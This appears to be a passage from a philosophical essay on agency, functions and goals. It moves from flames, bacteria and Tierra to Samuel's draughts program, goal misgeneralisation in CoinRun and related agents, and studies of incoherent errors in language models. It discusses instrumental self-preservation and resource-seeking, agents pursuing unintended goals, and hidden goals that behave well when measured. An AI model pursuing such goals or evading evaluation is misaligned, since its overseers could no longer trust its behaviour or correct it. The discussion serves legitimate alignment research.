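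A candle flame fails the third condition, in their view, because everything in it contributes to the same overall pattern. This is open to dispute, because the flame melts a pool of wax, which supplies fuel, and sets up a current of air, which supplies oxygen. One could describe these as two structures with different jobs. If so, whether a flame has parts with functions depends partly on how closely we look at it, which is a difficulty for an account on which functions are supposed to belong to the system itself.

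#### The trouble with copying

The organisational account has more trouble explaining the function of copying than the function of pumping blood. An animal's reproductive organs do not keep that animal alive, and Mossio and colleagues accept that the organs have no function relative to it. They suggest that the organs may have functions in a larger system of many generations, where the lineage produces individuals that in turn maintain it. They admitted in 2009 that nobody had yet worked out a theory of such systems, and the same three philosophers returned to the problem in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (2011).

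Capraru thinks parasites are a further problem for the organisational account. *Toxoplasma gondii* changes the behaviour of an infected mouse in a way that helps the parasite spread. The change doesn't keep the mouse alive or preserve the combination of the mouse and its parasites, so on the organisational account it would have no function, although its function is plainly to propagate the parasite. The selected-effects theory can account for this function, which makes it the more natural theory for Tierra.

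### From self-maintenance to agency

A system might have norms without doing anything about them. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, therefore ask for more before they call something an agent. They propose three conditions:

- *Individuality*: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, rather than relying on an observer to say where it ends.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system itself alters the terms on which it interacts with its surroundings.
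- *Normativity*: it does so in accordance with a norm that its own organisation generates.

They illustrate the conditions with cases that meet only two of them. Parkinson's tremors come from the person's own body but serve no norm. When a cat warms her kitten, the warming satisfies one of the kitten's norms, but the cat causes it, not the kitten.

Asymmetry is the least obvious of these conditions, because any system and its surroundings affect each other. If S is the state of the system and E the state of its surroundings, we can describe how both change over time:

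**dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E)**

Neither equation identifies an agent, since both have the same form. But the interaction takes place under certain conditions, and sometimes the system can change one of them. If p is such a condition, then during some stretch of time

**change in p = H(S)**

For example, the ground holds up a diver standing on a cliff. By moving her muscles, she changes her interaction with her surroundings, and gravity then pulls her down. Someone who slips off the cliff may fall in nearly the same way, but did not cause that change.

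A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions. It produces its own membrane, it changes how it swims, and this helps keep its metabolism running. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) argues that in agents, goals take the place of equilibria. The marble at the bottom of its bowl can stay there without doing anything, but a bacterium that stopped exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings would soon die.

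Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde use metabolism as their clearest example but do not require it. The processes that sustain one another could also be habits, or loops between sensing and moving. So the better reason to exclude the CoinRun agent is that nothing it does in the game helps keep any of its own processes going, not that it lacks a metabolism.

### A flame, a bacterium, a Tierran program and an AI service

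Mossio and colleagues discuss flames and living cells, and Barandiaran and colleagues discuss the bacterium. The other verdicts in the table come from applying their definitions.

| Case | Do its processes sustain one another? | Do its parts have functions on the organisational account? | Is it an agent on Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Yes | No | No, because it does not adjust how it draws in wax or air when they run short |
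| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tierran program | No | No | No |
| AI service, apart from the people who run it | Hardly | No | No |

The parts of a Tierran program have different jobs and together build another program, but they don't maintain each other. The program's instructions stay in memory whether or not it runs, and if a stray error damages its copying routine, nothing in the program repairs the damage. Ray compared the protection around each block of memory to a cell's membrane, but Tierra's operating system enforces that protection, while a bacterium makes its own membrane.

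A program can, however, prolong its existence by running well, because successfully executing certain difficult instructions moves it back in the reaper's queue for removal. The social programs come closer to closure, since each needs similar neighbours to copy itself, and programs of that sort produce those neighbours. But the group sustains itself, rather than each program doing so, as in the larger systems to which Mossio and colleagues appeal.

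The AI service might be a chatbot that a company runs in a data centre. It includes a trained model, many servers, and software that restarts a server after a crash. Restarting servers is a kind of upkeep, but the service doesn't make its own chips or arrange its own electricity supply, and engineers decided what counts as running properly. When the model gives bad answers, the customers suffer but the service doesn't necessarily break down, whereas a bacterium that keeps swimming away from food starves.

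The answer changes if we count the company that runs the chatbot as part of the system. Customers pay for the chatbot, and the company spends the money on electricity and on engineers who keep it running, so these parts do sustain one another. But the system that maintains itself is then a company with people in it, so this doesn't give the model norms of its own. Barandiaran and colleagues remark that people usually call a robot an agent because its parts hold together physically or because it does something its designer finds useful. The first reason doesn't apply to a chatbot service spread over several buildings.

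If the company also used the model to write and fix the software that runs the service, the model would contribute to its own upkeep, and the case for closure would be slightly stronger. That case would grow stronger with each job that passed from the engineers to the model.

A system could maintain itself completely and still have a purpose that its designers set, as the island plant showed. If biologists built a living cell because they wanted something that would survive, the cell would have a stake in its survival, but survival would also be the goal they had set. The organisational account can help to establish that a system has such a stake, but not where its goal came from.

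### How much autonomy is enough?

Roden also builds on self-maintenance, though he later doubted that every possible agent must maintain itself. His minimal agent needs only some **functional autonomy**, the capacity to use its surroundings to survive while becoming useful to other things. He imagines posthumans with at least as much of it as we have.

Self-maintenance seems to be a matter of degree, but the degree depends on the surroundings. Tierra gives a rough illustration, though with reproduction instead of survival. The same 45-instruction parasite cannot reproduce alone, reproduces well among ancestors, whose routine it exploits, and soon dies out among immune hosts. Survival varies in the same way, since a cactus does better than a water lily in a desert and worse in a pond. We can rank two systems in a given place, but there may be no ranking that holds everywhere.

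Disconnection depends on whether a system relies on people in particular, so it does not begin at any set degree of functional autonomy. A healthy adult has far more functional autonomy than an engineered bacterium, but remains a member of the Wide Human because the adult's abilities come largely from living among others. If the bacterium escapes from a laboratory and multiplies in a ditch, it may have left the Wide Human, since it needs only water and food.

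Dependence on people comes in degrees too. One machine may need an engineer every hour, and another only once a year. A practical test would be how long a system could keep going if people stopped contributing anything, and whether it could replace its parts as they wore out. One might say that disconnection begins once a system could carry on indefinitely. This boundary is vague, because even a species dies out eventually, but there can still be clear cases on either side of it. Roden's conditions about agency and purposes would still apply.

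Tierra's programs evolved tricks that nobody designed, but they depend entirely on a computer that people keep running. Tierra supplies their processors, enforces their boundaries and searches memory on their behalf. Ray confined them to a simulated computer partly because he feared that code evolving on real machines might turn into viruses that would be hard to eradicate. The real computer treats them only as data, like the text in a word processor's file. Their language has just 32 instructions, none of which acts on anything outside the simulation, so a program cannot affect the power supply. The programs run for as long as somebody finds them worth studying. Because people also learn from studying them, the programs clearly belong to the Wide Human.

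## A draughts program that outplayed its author and a game agent that learned the wrong goal

Ray's programs found new ways of copying themselves, but they probably weren't trying to do anything. A program that plays draughts, which Americans call checkers, has a more obvious aim. In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, described a draughts program he had written that had learned to play better than he could. It used that ability only to try to win at draughts.

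Samuel's program chose a move by looking a few moves ahead and scoring the positions it could reach. The score was a weighted sum of features of the board, such as the difference in the number of pieces. Samuel supplied a list of features that he thought might matter, but the program learned the weights for most of them itself. It compared a position's initial score with the score it got by looking ahead, then adjusted the weights to bring the two closer together. After eight or ten hours of play, it played better than Samuel did.

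He fixed the importance of being ahead in pieces so that the program could not adjust it. This gave the learning a direction. If he had fixed nothing, the program could have made its scores agree perfectly by giving every position the same score, without learning anything about draughts.

Samuel set the program's aim, even though it acquired its skill through practice. In one version of draughts, each player tries to lose all their pieces. If Samuel had programmed those rules and reversed the fixed feature, the same procedure would presumably have produced a good player of the losing game. So even a large gain in powers need not bring an independent purpose. This is consistent with Roden's view that new powers are necessary but not sufficient for the independence he describes.

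### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

In May 1960 Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* that machines that learn could be dangerous even if they only pursued the purposes people gave them. He argued that such machines can exceed their designers in some respects and may act too fast for anyone to intervene, so people should make sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Wiener imagined a machine that learns to wage war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game do not match the country's interests, the machine may find a policy that wins under those rules but ruins the country.

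Samuel published a reply in *Science* that September and called it a refutation. He wrote that a machine has no will of its own and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer set. He thought a gap would always remain between carrying out people's wishes and having a will, however elaborate machines became.

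This does not really answer Wiener, because the war machine can be dangerous without a will of its own. It follows its makers' instructions, and they gave it the wrong ones. Both men could accept that Samuel's program had no purpose of its own and still disagree about how worried to be.

Samuel's claim that nothing comes out which has not been put in is also ambiguous. A programmer can put something into a machine by intending it to be there, or just by causing it to be there. Samuel intended his draughts program to play to win, so the difference hardly mattered in that case, but it matters a great deal for a trained network, whose makers may unknowingly cause it to have an aim.

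### Ends that people impose

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, agrees with Samuel about where a machine's ends come from, but expects more surprises. The paper starts from Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An oak has a source of growth within itself. A wooden bed can burn or rot because it is wood, but nothing in the wood is directed towards being slept on. Fourie holds that an AI system, however complicated, is like the bed because people impose its ends through design, training and deployment.

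He then asks why such a system might acquire *instrumental goals*, such as preserving itself or gathering resources, which are useful for reaching other ends. Part of his answer is Aristotle's notion of **hypothetical necessity**, meaning what must be the case if a certain end is to be achieved. Building a house, for example, requires bricks and beams. Likewise, a robot that has to deliver parcels for a month must keep its battery charged, even if nobody listed charging among its tasks. On this view, self-preservation can follow from an end that has nothing to do with survival, if that end takes long enough to achieve.

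People may also impose different ends on a system at different levels. If trainers reward long-range planning and users then run the system where resources are scarce, the system may need to acquire resources even though neither group asked it to.

The rest of Fourie's answer is accident. Aristotle describes a man who goes to market and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Each had a reason to be there, but neither went there to meet the other. Fourie thinks training data, users' requests and the surroundings can coincide in a similar way and produce behaviour that looks goal-directed but was not required by the imposed end.

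Hypothetical necessity explains steps towards a set goal, so it does not produce independent purposes. If the parcel robot no longer had to deliver anything, it would not need to charge its battery. Accident is more interesting because its effects can last. If the man meets a debtor at market by chance and then starts going every week in the hope of meeting more, the accident has given him a new purpose. Something similar could presumably happen to a machine during training. Fourie could still call the machine's new purpose an imposed end, since people ran the training, but "imposed" would then no longer mean that anyone wanted it.

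He concludes that people cannot remove instrumental goals as they would remove bugs, so they should manage them, for example by shortening the period over which a system plans. This is reasonable advice about the robot's battery, but it does not apply to every unwanted goal, because trainers have sometimes removed one by changing the training.

### The coin at the end of the level

*CoinRun* is the standard example. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting any of the fixed or moving obstacles in between kills the character. The only reward is for collecting the coin. A computer generates the levels, so trainers can supply as many different ones as they like.

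Langosco and colleagues generally trained their game agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The CoinRun agent received 10 points for a coin and nothing for anything else. When they moved the coin to random reachable places without training the agent further, it usually still went to the end of the level.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%, just by bumping into it. The researchers thought the trained agent's small advantage probably came from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

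These percentages are not comparable with the results of Langosco and colleagues, who scored their agent differently. Armstrong and his colleagues were also promoting their company's remedy for the problem. But in an independent check reported in *Goal Misgeneralization*, the agent earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it probably did not find the coin by sight.

"It ignores the coin" is a good summary of what Langosco and colleagues saw, but perhaps not an exact one, because the coin may have had some influence on some agents. They calculated how often an agent that ignored the coin would run into it by chance, and their own agent missed the coin slightly less often than such an agent would.

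The agent became much better at pursuing the coin when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to make a large difference.

#### Did the trainers ask for the wrong thing?

Wiener worried about people putting the wrong purpose into a machine, but the CoinRun trainers rewarded exactly what they wanted. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes the two problems. In *goal misspecification*, the objective used in training fails to capture what people want, as in Wiener's war game. In *goal misgeneralisation*, which can happen even when the objective is perfect, the system learns a goal that looks right in training but turns out to be wrong afterwards.

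Samuel's remark is only partly true of the CoinRun agent, because its trainers caused it to run to the right but did not intend it to. The agent learned to do this from a regularity in the levels that nobody had meant as an instruction.

Sometimes there is no clear intention to compare the behaviour with. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it usually chose the gem (89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line lay in its way). Choosing the gem was a mistake if the trainers wanted the agent to collect lines, but not if they wanted it to collect yellow things.

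### A wrong goal or a loss of skill?

An agent that fails a new test may just lack the skill to pass it, so Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure separately. They counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck, and measured these failures on ordinary levels with the coin at the end. They counted goal misgeneralisation when the agent missed a moved coin but still reached the end of the level, because getting past the monsters and pits showed that it had kept its skill.

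They also tried to make the distinction formal, using the comparison between agents and devices described earlier. On this definition, a system has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and its behaviour fits the agent explanation better than the device explanation. They tested the definition on paths they had constructed themselves on a grid of 20 squares by 20:

| How the path was constructed | Probability that it belongs to an agent |
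|---|---|
| Goes to the goal wherever the goal is | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it happens to meet a memorised route | 0.0674 |

The method separates the wanderer from the other two, but it scores the right and wrong goals the same, so only the low reward distinguishes them. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger worlds.

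*Goal Misgeneralization* also requires that the system be able to do the intended task in the new setting. The paper provisionally counts a system as able to do a task if a little further training would make it do the task well. Without this requirement, we might blame an agent's goal when the agent lacked the ability to do better.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and then judging them. Improving its predictions will help if it predicts badly, but if it judges results by the wrong standard, better predictions will only help it reach the wrong result more efficiently.

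#### Following the wrong partner

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that showed both kinds of failure. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. It gained reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each wrong one. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner.

The experimenters then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent still found its way around the obstacles as well as before, but it followed its new partner and scored much worse than it would have by moving at random. It kept following even though it could observe that it was losing points. When the experimenters instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

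Turning the view upside down took away the agent's ability to find its way, but changing the partner did not. That skill is also why the agent lost so much with the bad partner, since an agent that stood still would have lost nothing.

The agent came from an earlier project on learning from others, and no experimenter had set the example up to go wrong. This makes it better evidence that such failures happen in ordinary research, though it does not show how common they are.

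### What researchers have found since

We can't rely on a few unusual cases in training to solve the problem every time, despite the result with 2% of levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. For a mouse in a maze whose cheese is nearly always in one corner, going to that corner is a *proxy goal*, one that leads to the right behaviour in most training levels but not in all situations.

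Suppose the mouse scores between 0 and 1 in each maze, and the cheese is somewhere else in one maze out of a hundred. A mouse that always goes to the corner can lose at most 1 point in that maze, so its average is at most 0.01 below the best possible. If the trainers stop once the average is within 0.02 of the best, they may stop with this mouse. More generally, let α be the proportion of training levels in which the two goals come apart, and ε the shortfall that the trainers will tolerate. Then a policy that pursues the wrong goal can pass whenever

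**α ≤ ε**

The condition shows that the wrong goal can get through, not that it will, so it doesn't conflict with what happened in CoinRun.

The remedy they propose is to train on the mazes where the mouse does worst compared with how well it could have done. This shortfall is its *regret*:

**regret = the best possible score in the maze − the mouse's score**

If the mouse ignores the cheese, the trainer keeps choosing mazes where the cheese is far from the corner, so going to the corner no longer brings reward. A mouse that can see the maze could in principle act optimally in every maze, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. In theory, if training gets the worst-case regret to within ε of 0, the mouse will fall short of the best possible result by at most ε on average in any mixture of the mazes the trainer can choose from, including mazes that hardly occurred in training.

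In the experiments, existing versions of this method still sometimes produced the wrong goal, though less often than ordinary training did. The guarantee also assumes that the trainers can create situations that reveal which goal the system has learned, and reward the right behaviour in them. It would not have helped the generals in Wiener's example, because their rules for winning were wrong.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how an agent's whole training history shapes the goals it pursues. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in a maze, then trained most of them again with a different object. Afterwards, they offered each agent pairs of objects, including some in colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first.

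The training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences among unfamiliar objects. Even so, when Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, the scores correctly predicted the agent's favourite in 89.73% of pairs left out of the calculation. After training on the second object, the agents also tended to keep valuing features of the first, even features the second lacked. Reversing the order of the two rounds could change an agent's final preferences.

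So an agent can keep pursuing a goal from an earlier stage of training after its trainers have stopped caring about it. Trainers who check only what they rewarded last may misjudge what the agent will do. It is also hard to predict which feature an agent will pursue. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas the agent with the yellow gem had favoured colour.

Another line of work tries to read the goal directly from the program. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a set of branching rules that a person can read. The agent had to reach a goal that was always in the top right-hand corner, and it succeeded every time. But the tree showed that it had learned only to avoid lava and keep an empty space on its left, so in practice it followed the wall. When the experimenters varied the positions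 of the goal and the lava during training, the agent learned to cope with the changes.

The wall-follower shows why the word "goal" needs care. Nothing in its rules refers to a corner, but someone who hadn't read them might have thought it was heading for the corner. One could say that its goal was to follow the wall, though it is simpler to say that it followed rules and had no goal.

### When did the agent acquire its goal?

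The CoinRun agent more plausibly has a goal, because it can get around many different obstacles. The experimenters did not retrain it for the test, so its skill stayed the same and it was presumably already heading for the end of the level before the test.

*Goal Misgeneralization* counts any task that a system performs well in a setting as one of its goals in that setting, even if nothing inside the system represents that task. In training, the agent was good at both collecting coins and reaching the end of the level, so it had both goals. When the coin was moved, the agent had only the goal of reaching the end. This definition seems to imply that someone can remove one of an agent's goals by moving a coin, without changing the agent.

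That is a convenient summary of behaviour but an odd account of how an agent acquires a purpose. It seems better to ask what the agent would have done in training if the coin had been elsewhere. By the end of training, it would have run past the coin.

Looking inside the agent does not neatly settle what goal it learned. The agent has a *critic*, which estimates during training how much reward is likely to follow, and an *actor*, which chooses the moves. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest values to being next to the end wall, with or without a coin. They then made the wall permeable. If the actor had followed the critic's estimates, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but it went straight through and kept moving right in all 114 trials. The critic is the part that looks most like a record of what the agent values, but it wrongly predicts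 what the agent does.

#### Did new powers produce the new goal?

The agent began as a network of random numbers and could do very little. During training it got better at jumping and dodging, and it also came to head right. Reward strengthened both the skills and the habit of heading right because they helped the agent reach the coin. Training thus changed the agent's powers and also gave it a goal that nobody had intended. Someone who claims that independent purposes require new powers could therefore cite CoinRun as support.

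It is weak support, though. An agent needs some skill to pursue anything in CoinRun, but skill does not explain why this agent pursued the end of the level instead of the coin. To explain that, we can compare it with an agent trained the same way but with the coin in more varied places. Both agents learn to get past the obstacles, and they differ mainly because only the second agent's training encouraged it to learn where the coin was.

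The second agent can find a coin and the first cannot. If that counts as an extra power, then the first agent, which has the unintended goal, has fewer powers. Its wrong goal comes from something it never learned, which differs from the common worry that a machine will become powerful enough to have its own purposes.

The experiment by Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the first agent was missing. Their method worked out two possible goals from the training levels and from unrewarded exploration of the new ones. A person chose the right goal, and the agent trained for another 100,000 steps, compared with the original 200 million. It then got the coin in 71.70% of levels. This suggests that the agent already had most of the necessary skill, although it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

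Samuel's program gained great skill and kept the aim he gave it. The CoinRun agent gained skill in much the same way but ended up with an aim that nobody gave it. The difference was in how well the training, and whatever else the makers had fixed, separated the intended aim from others that would have led to the same moves. Increasing skill can't explain the difference, because it happened in both cases.

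### Learning from consequences

So far we have judged a system's goals by how it behaves, or by how it would behave in other circumstances. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, thinks that having a goal depends on the system's history. He wants a minimal account of agency that would explain why we might call a game-playing program an agent but not a program that sorts photographs.

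He begins with the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that an agent must learn to respond to its surroundings. A bird that finds red pellets tasty learns to peck at them. A state in its visual system indicates that there are red pellets, and this state comes to cause pecking *because* it indicates them. The learning requirement rules out thermostats, because their makers have already connected the right response to the right temperature.

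Butlin objects that this is too broad. AlexNet, a program that labels photographs, also learns to respond to its inputs. During training it receives a photograph, gives each possible label a probability, and then receives the correct label. An automatic procedure adjusts it to make that label more likely next time. It learns to label photographs of pandas "panda", but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

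He thinks the difference lies in what each program learns from. AlexNet's answer has no effect on which photograph comes next. In *reinforcement learning*, the method that produced the CoinRun agent, the system's actions change the situations it faces later, and nobody tells it the correct move. It has to learn which moves lead to situations where it can get more reward.

Butlin illustrates this with Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward that should follow from taking an action *a* in a situation *s*. After each action, the method moves the estimate in the direction of the error:

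**error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)**

Here R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action in it, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a player has to climb a crate and then jump to a coin worth 10 points. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and for simplicity each correction removes the whole error. The first time the player makes the jump, the error is 10 + 0 − 0, so the estimate for jumping becomes 10. The next time it climbs the crate, it gets no reward, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, so the estimate for climbing becomes 9. The player will now tend to climb the crate, even though climbing itself has never earned it points.

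Butlin calls such behaviour *instrumental*, because the system does it for its consequences. On his account, something is an agent only if it has learned to act as it does through a process sensitive to those consequences. He builds on the selected-effects theory of functions, arguing that learning resembles selection because it preserves the features of a system that have the right effects. Learning can therefore give functions to parts of AlexNet, but a whole system gets a goal only by learning from the results of its own actions.

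The homing torpedo would not be an agent on this account, because it did not learn to steer. Samuel's program probably would be, because its moves changed the positions it faced later and it learned from how the game developed. A language model that has only learned to predict the next word would not be one, because its guesses in training have no effect on the text it sees next.

#### The exact mimic

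Suppose engineers record the move that the CoinRun agent makes in every situation. They then train a second network to reproduce these moves, giving it the correct answer each time, as they would with AlexNet. If the training succeeds perfectly, the two networks behave identically, jumping the same pits and running past the same coins.

Butlin holds that the copy is not an agent and has no goal. It jumps at a certain point because the recording contained a jump there. The jump was in the recording because it had been useful to the original, but the copy's training did not depend on where jumping led. He accepts that the same reasoning applies to living things, so a perfect replica of an adult human that appeared by chance in a swamp would not yet be an agent.

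Butlin's account also implies that an agent keeps its goals when its learning stops. Engineers often train a system and then freeze its weights before using it. The system's actions still have the right history, so Butlin counts it as an agent.

A system's history matters because it explains why the system is the way it is. Butlin points out that theories based on what a system is doing at the moment do not easily distinguish AlexNet from a game-playing network, because neither does much reasoning before it produces an answer.

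But this account has a drawback, because anyone standing in the mimic's way would face exactly the same manoeuvres as with the original. A machine's history is useful evidence when we want to predict or prevent what it will do, but the difference between these two histories should not change our predictions.

CoinRun raises another difficulty, which Butlin does not discuss. On his account, the agent's actions are successful if they contribute to greater reward, and the only reward was for coins. So it seems that the agent's goal was to get coins, and that it failed at its own goal when it ran past one. Butlin might reply that nothing in the agent's history makes coins the goal rather than the end of the level, because the two always went together in training. But then the history does not determine which goal the agent has, and we need the test with the moved coin to find out.

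Perhaps Butlin has identified a different sense of "goal". He says that people use the word in several ways, and that he wants to explain the standards by which we can judge an agent's actions. The CoinRun agent could have one goal in the sense of a standard set by its training, and another in the sense of an end its behaviour is directed towards. An independent purpose, as defined here, is a goal in the second sense, and the mimic can have one.

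#### Functions from deployment

A system's history may not be the right source for its functions either. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for a 2026 conference, proposes that an AI system has a **deployment function** to do something if people design, deploy or use it for that. If a company offers a chatbot for answering factual questions, the chatbot has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict words.

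Parts of the system then have functions if they contribute to the whole system's purpose, even if nobody knows how. The paper compares this with Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because of minerals that form tiny plates inside it. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would last, so on this view forming the plates was a function of the minerals.

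The paper is about what the internal states of AI systems represent and does not offer a theory of goals or agency, but its proposal leads to a different conclusion about the mimic. If we use the original and the copy for the same job, they have the same function, whatever their histories. Either one would be doing its job badly if a company used it to collect coins, but not if the company used it to check whether levels have a clear route to the end.

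This fits how we treated the desk phones. It also explains why an engineer might not care how a system came about, as long as it does its present job.

The proposal would be less helpful for explaining why the agent goes the wrong way. Suppose that some part of the network makes the agent keep heading right. When the coin is elsewhere, this part does not help to collect it, so in that setting it has no deployment function, or at best has one that it fails to perform. Yet we would need to understand this part to predict where the agent will go. Deployment functions come from what people want, so we can use them to see that the agent is not doing its job, but not to work out what it is doing instead.

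## Language models that err, misread instructions or seem to want something

The CoinRun agent's trainers moved the coin to find out where the agent was heading. It is harder to find a comparable test when a language model goes wrong. These models write text a word or part of a word at a time, and companies now connect them to other software so that they can carry out tasks. Suppose a man asks one to tidy a folder of holiday photographs and it deletes half of them. It may have made a chance error and would have done something else on another try. It may have misread "tidy" as "make smaller". Or it may have been pursuing some other goal that the photographs interfered with.

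The deletion alone doesn't show what caused it, so an experimenter has to run further tests. If the model slipped, repeating the same request many times should produce varied results. If it misread the request, a clearer one should prevent the deletion. If it has a different goal, it should keep deleting photographs in both tests, at least as long as deleting them serves that goal.

### Scattered error

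Much of the worry about advanced AI assumes that a very intelligent system would pursue a single goal relentlessly, so that a wrong goal would be disastrous. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that a system could also go wrong by pursuing no consistent goal, as people often do. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a group that includes him, set out to measure which of these happens. They usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

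**error = bias² + variance**

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers spread around their own average. The share of the error that comes from variance is the model's **incoherence**:

**incoherence = variance ÷ error**

For example, empty kitchen scales should read 0. If they always read 3, the average is 3, so the squared bias is 9 and the variance is 0. If they read 3 half the time and −3 the other half, the average is 0, so there is no bias, but every reading is 3 away from the average, so the variance is 9.

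| Readings with nothing on the scales | Average | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 three times in four, otherwise −3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 6.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 and −3 equally often | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

All three sets of scales have the same total error, but they differ in how much of it is bias and how much is variance. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of the formula that works with probabilities. In this version, bias is a tendency to pick one particular wrong answer, and variance is a tendency to switch between answers.

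The models tested were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. All were current when the work began in summer 2025, and all reason at some length before answering. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety. Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked one particular question about disconnecting it.

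For every task and model, the errors became more scattered as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain part of this. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared long and short attempts at the same question, and found that the long ones were about as accurate but much more scattered. The length may still be a symptom rather than a cause, since a model might reason for longer because it has already gone wrong. When the researchers raised the amount of reasoning a model was allowed, its errors became slightly less scattered, except in Sonnet 4.

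Model size had mixed effects. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent, but on the hardest questions their errors were as scattered as those of smaller models or more so, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function step by step. As these models got larger, their bias (consistent error) shrank faster than their variance (scattered error), which suggests that they learned what to aim for before they learned to reach it reliably.

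In their summary, Hägele and colleagues call the finding about long tasks their most robust. They think it is some evidence that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. They imagine a model that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

Averaging reduces this kind of error. When several of o4-mini's answers to a question were combined, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same. Averaging is little help to the man with the photographs, because a model can't repeat and average the deletion of his files as it can its answers to a question.

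### What a steady error shows

A steady bias is not enough for a goal. The scales that always read 3 have an incoherence of 0, but neither they nor the spreadsheet that always gets the same wrong total is pursuing anything. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post, says that even a rock is extremely coherent by this measure. It also argues that the small models that imitated the downhill procedure made steady errors because they couldn't follow the path, not because they had a different goal, and that we can therefore learn little from their improvement with size about whether a capable model would have a wrong goal.

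Scattered results don't rule out a goal either. The thermostat that an electrician wired backwards makes a warm room hotter and a cool room colder. Suppose it is set to 20 degrees, and the room ends up at 30 on half the days and at 10 on the others. The average is 20, so the bias is 0 and the incoherence is 1, even though the thermostat drives the room away from 20 degrees every day.

A commenter under the post raises a related problem about games in which the best strategy is partly random. Anyone who always plays rock in rock, paper, scissors soon loses, so a good player varies her moves. She looks less scattered if we record how often she wins over a long match than if we record her moves. The results of the formal tests of goal-directedness likewise depended on which outcomes the investigator chose to look at.

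When there are only two possible outcomes, the measure adds nothing to the failure rate. Count a success as 0 and a failure as 1, and suppose that a model fails in a proportion *p* of its attempts at a task. Its average score is *p*, so:

**error = p, bias² = p², variance = p − p², and incoherence = 1 − p**

A model that fails once in a hundred attempts has an incoherence of 0.99, whatever the reason for the failure. The same would be true of a night watchman who steals only when someone has left the safe open, if that happens one night in a hundred and we treat all nights alike. His thefts would look like lapses. But he steals every time the safe is open, so if we treat those nights as a separate task, his incoherence is 0. To learn whether a rare failure is a lapse, an experimenter has to find out what was different when it happened.

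The measure can still provide evidence about goals. Another commenter argues that a highly skilled system with a fixed wrong aim should usually fail in the same way each time, as the CoinRun agent did, so widely scattered failures count somewhat against such an aim. This is reasonable for a system that shows its aim during the tests, but it doesn't help with one that behaves well whenever it is measured. Hägele and colleagues accept that their method needs a well-defined right answer and can't uncover hidden goals.

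The researchers also accept that bias could dominate if trainers rewarded the wrong thing. A more capable model would then pursue the wrong target more reliably, as Wiener's war-playing machine would. A reply to the post, written on the researchers' behalf, conceded that "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for safety. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

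### The shutdown tests

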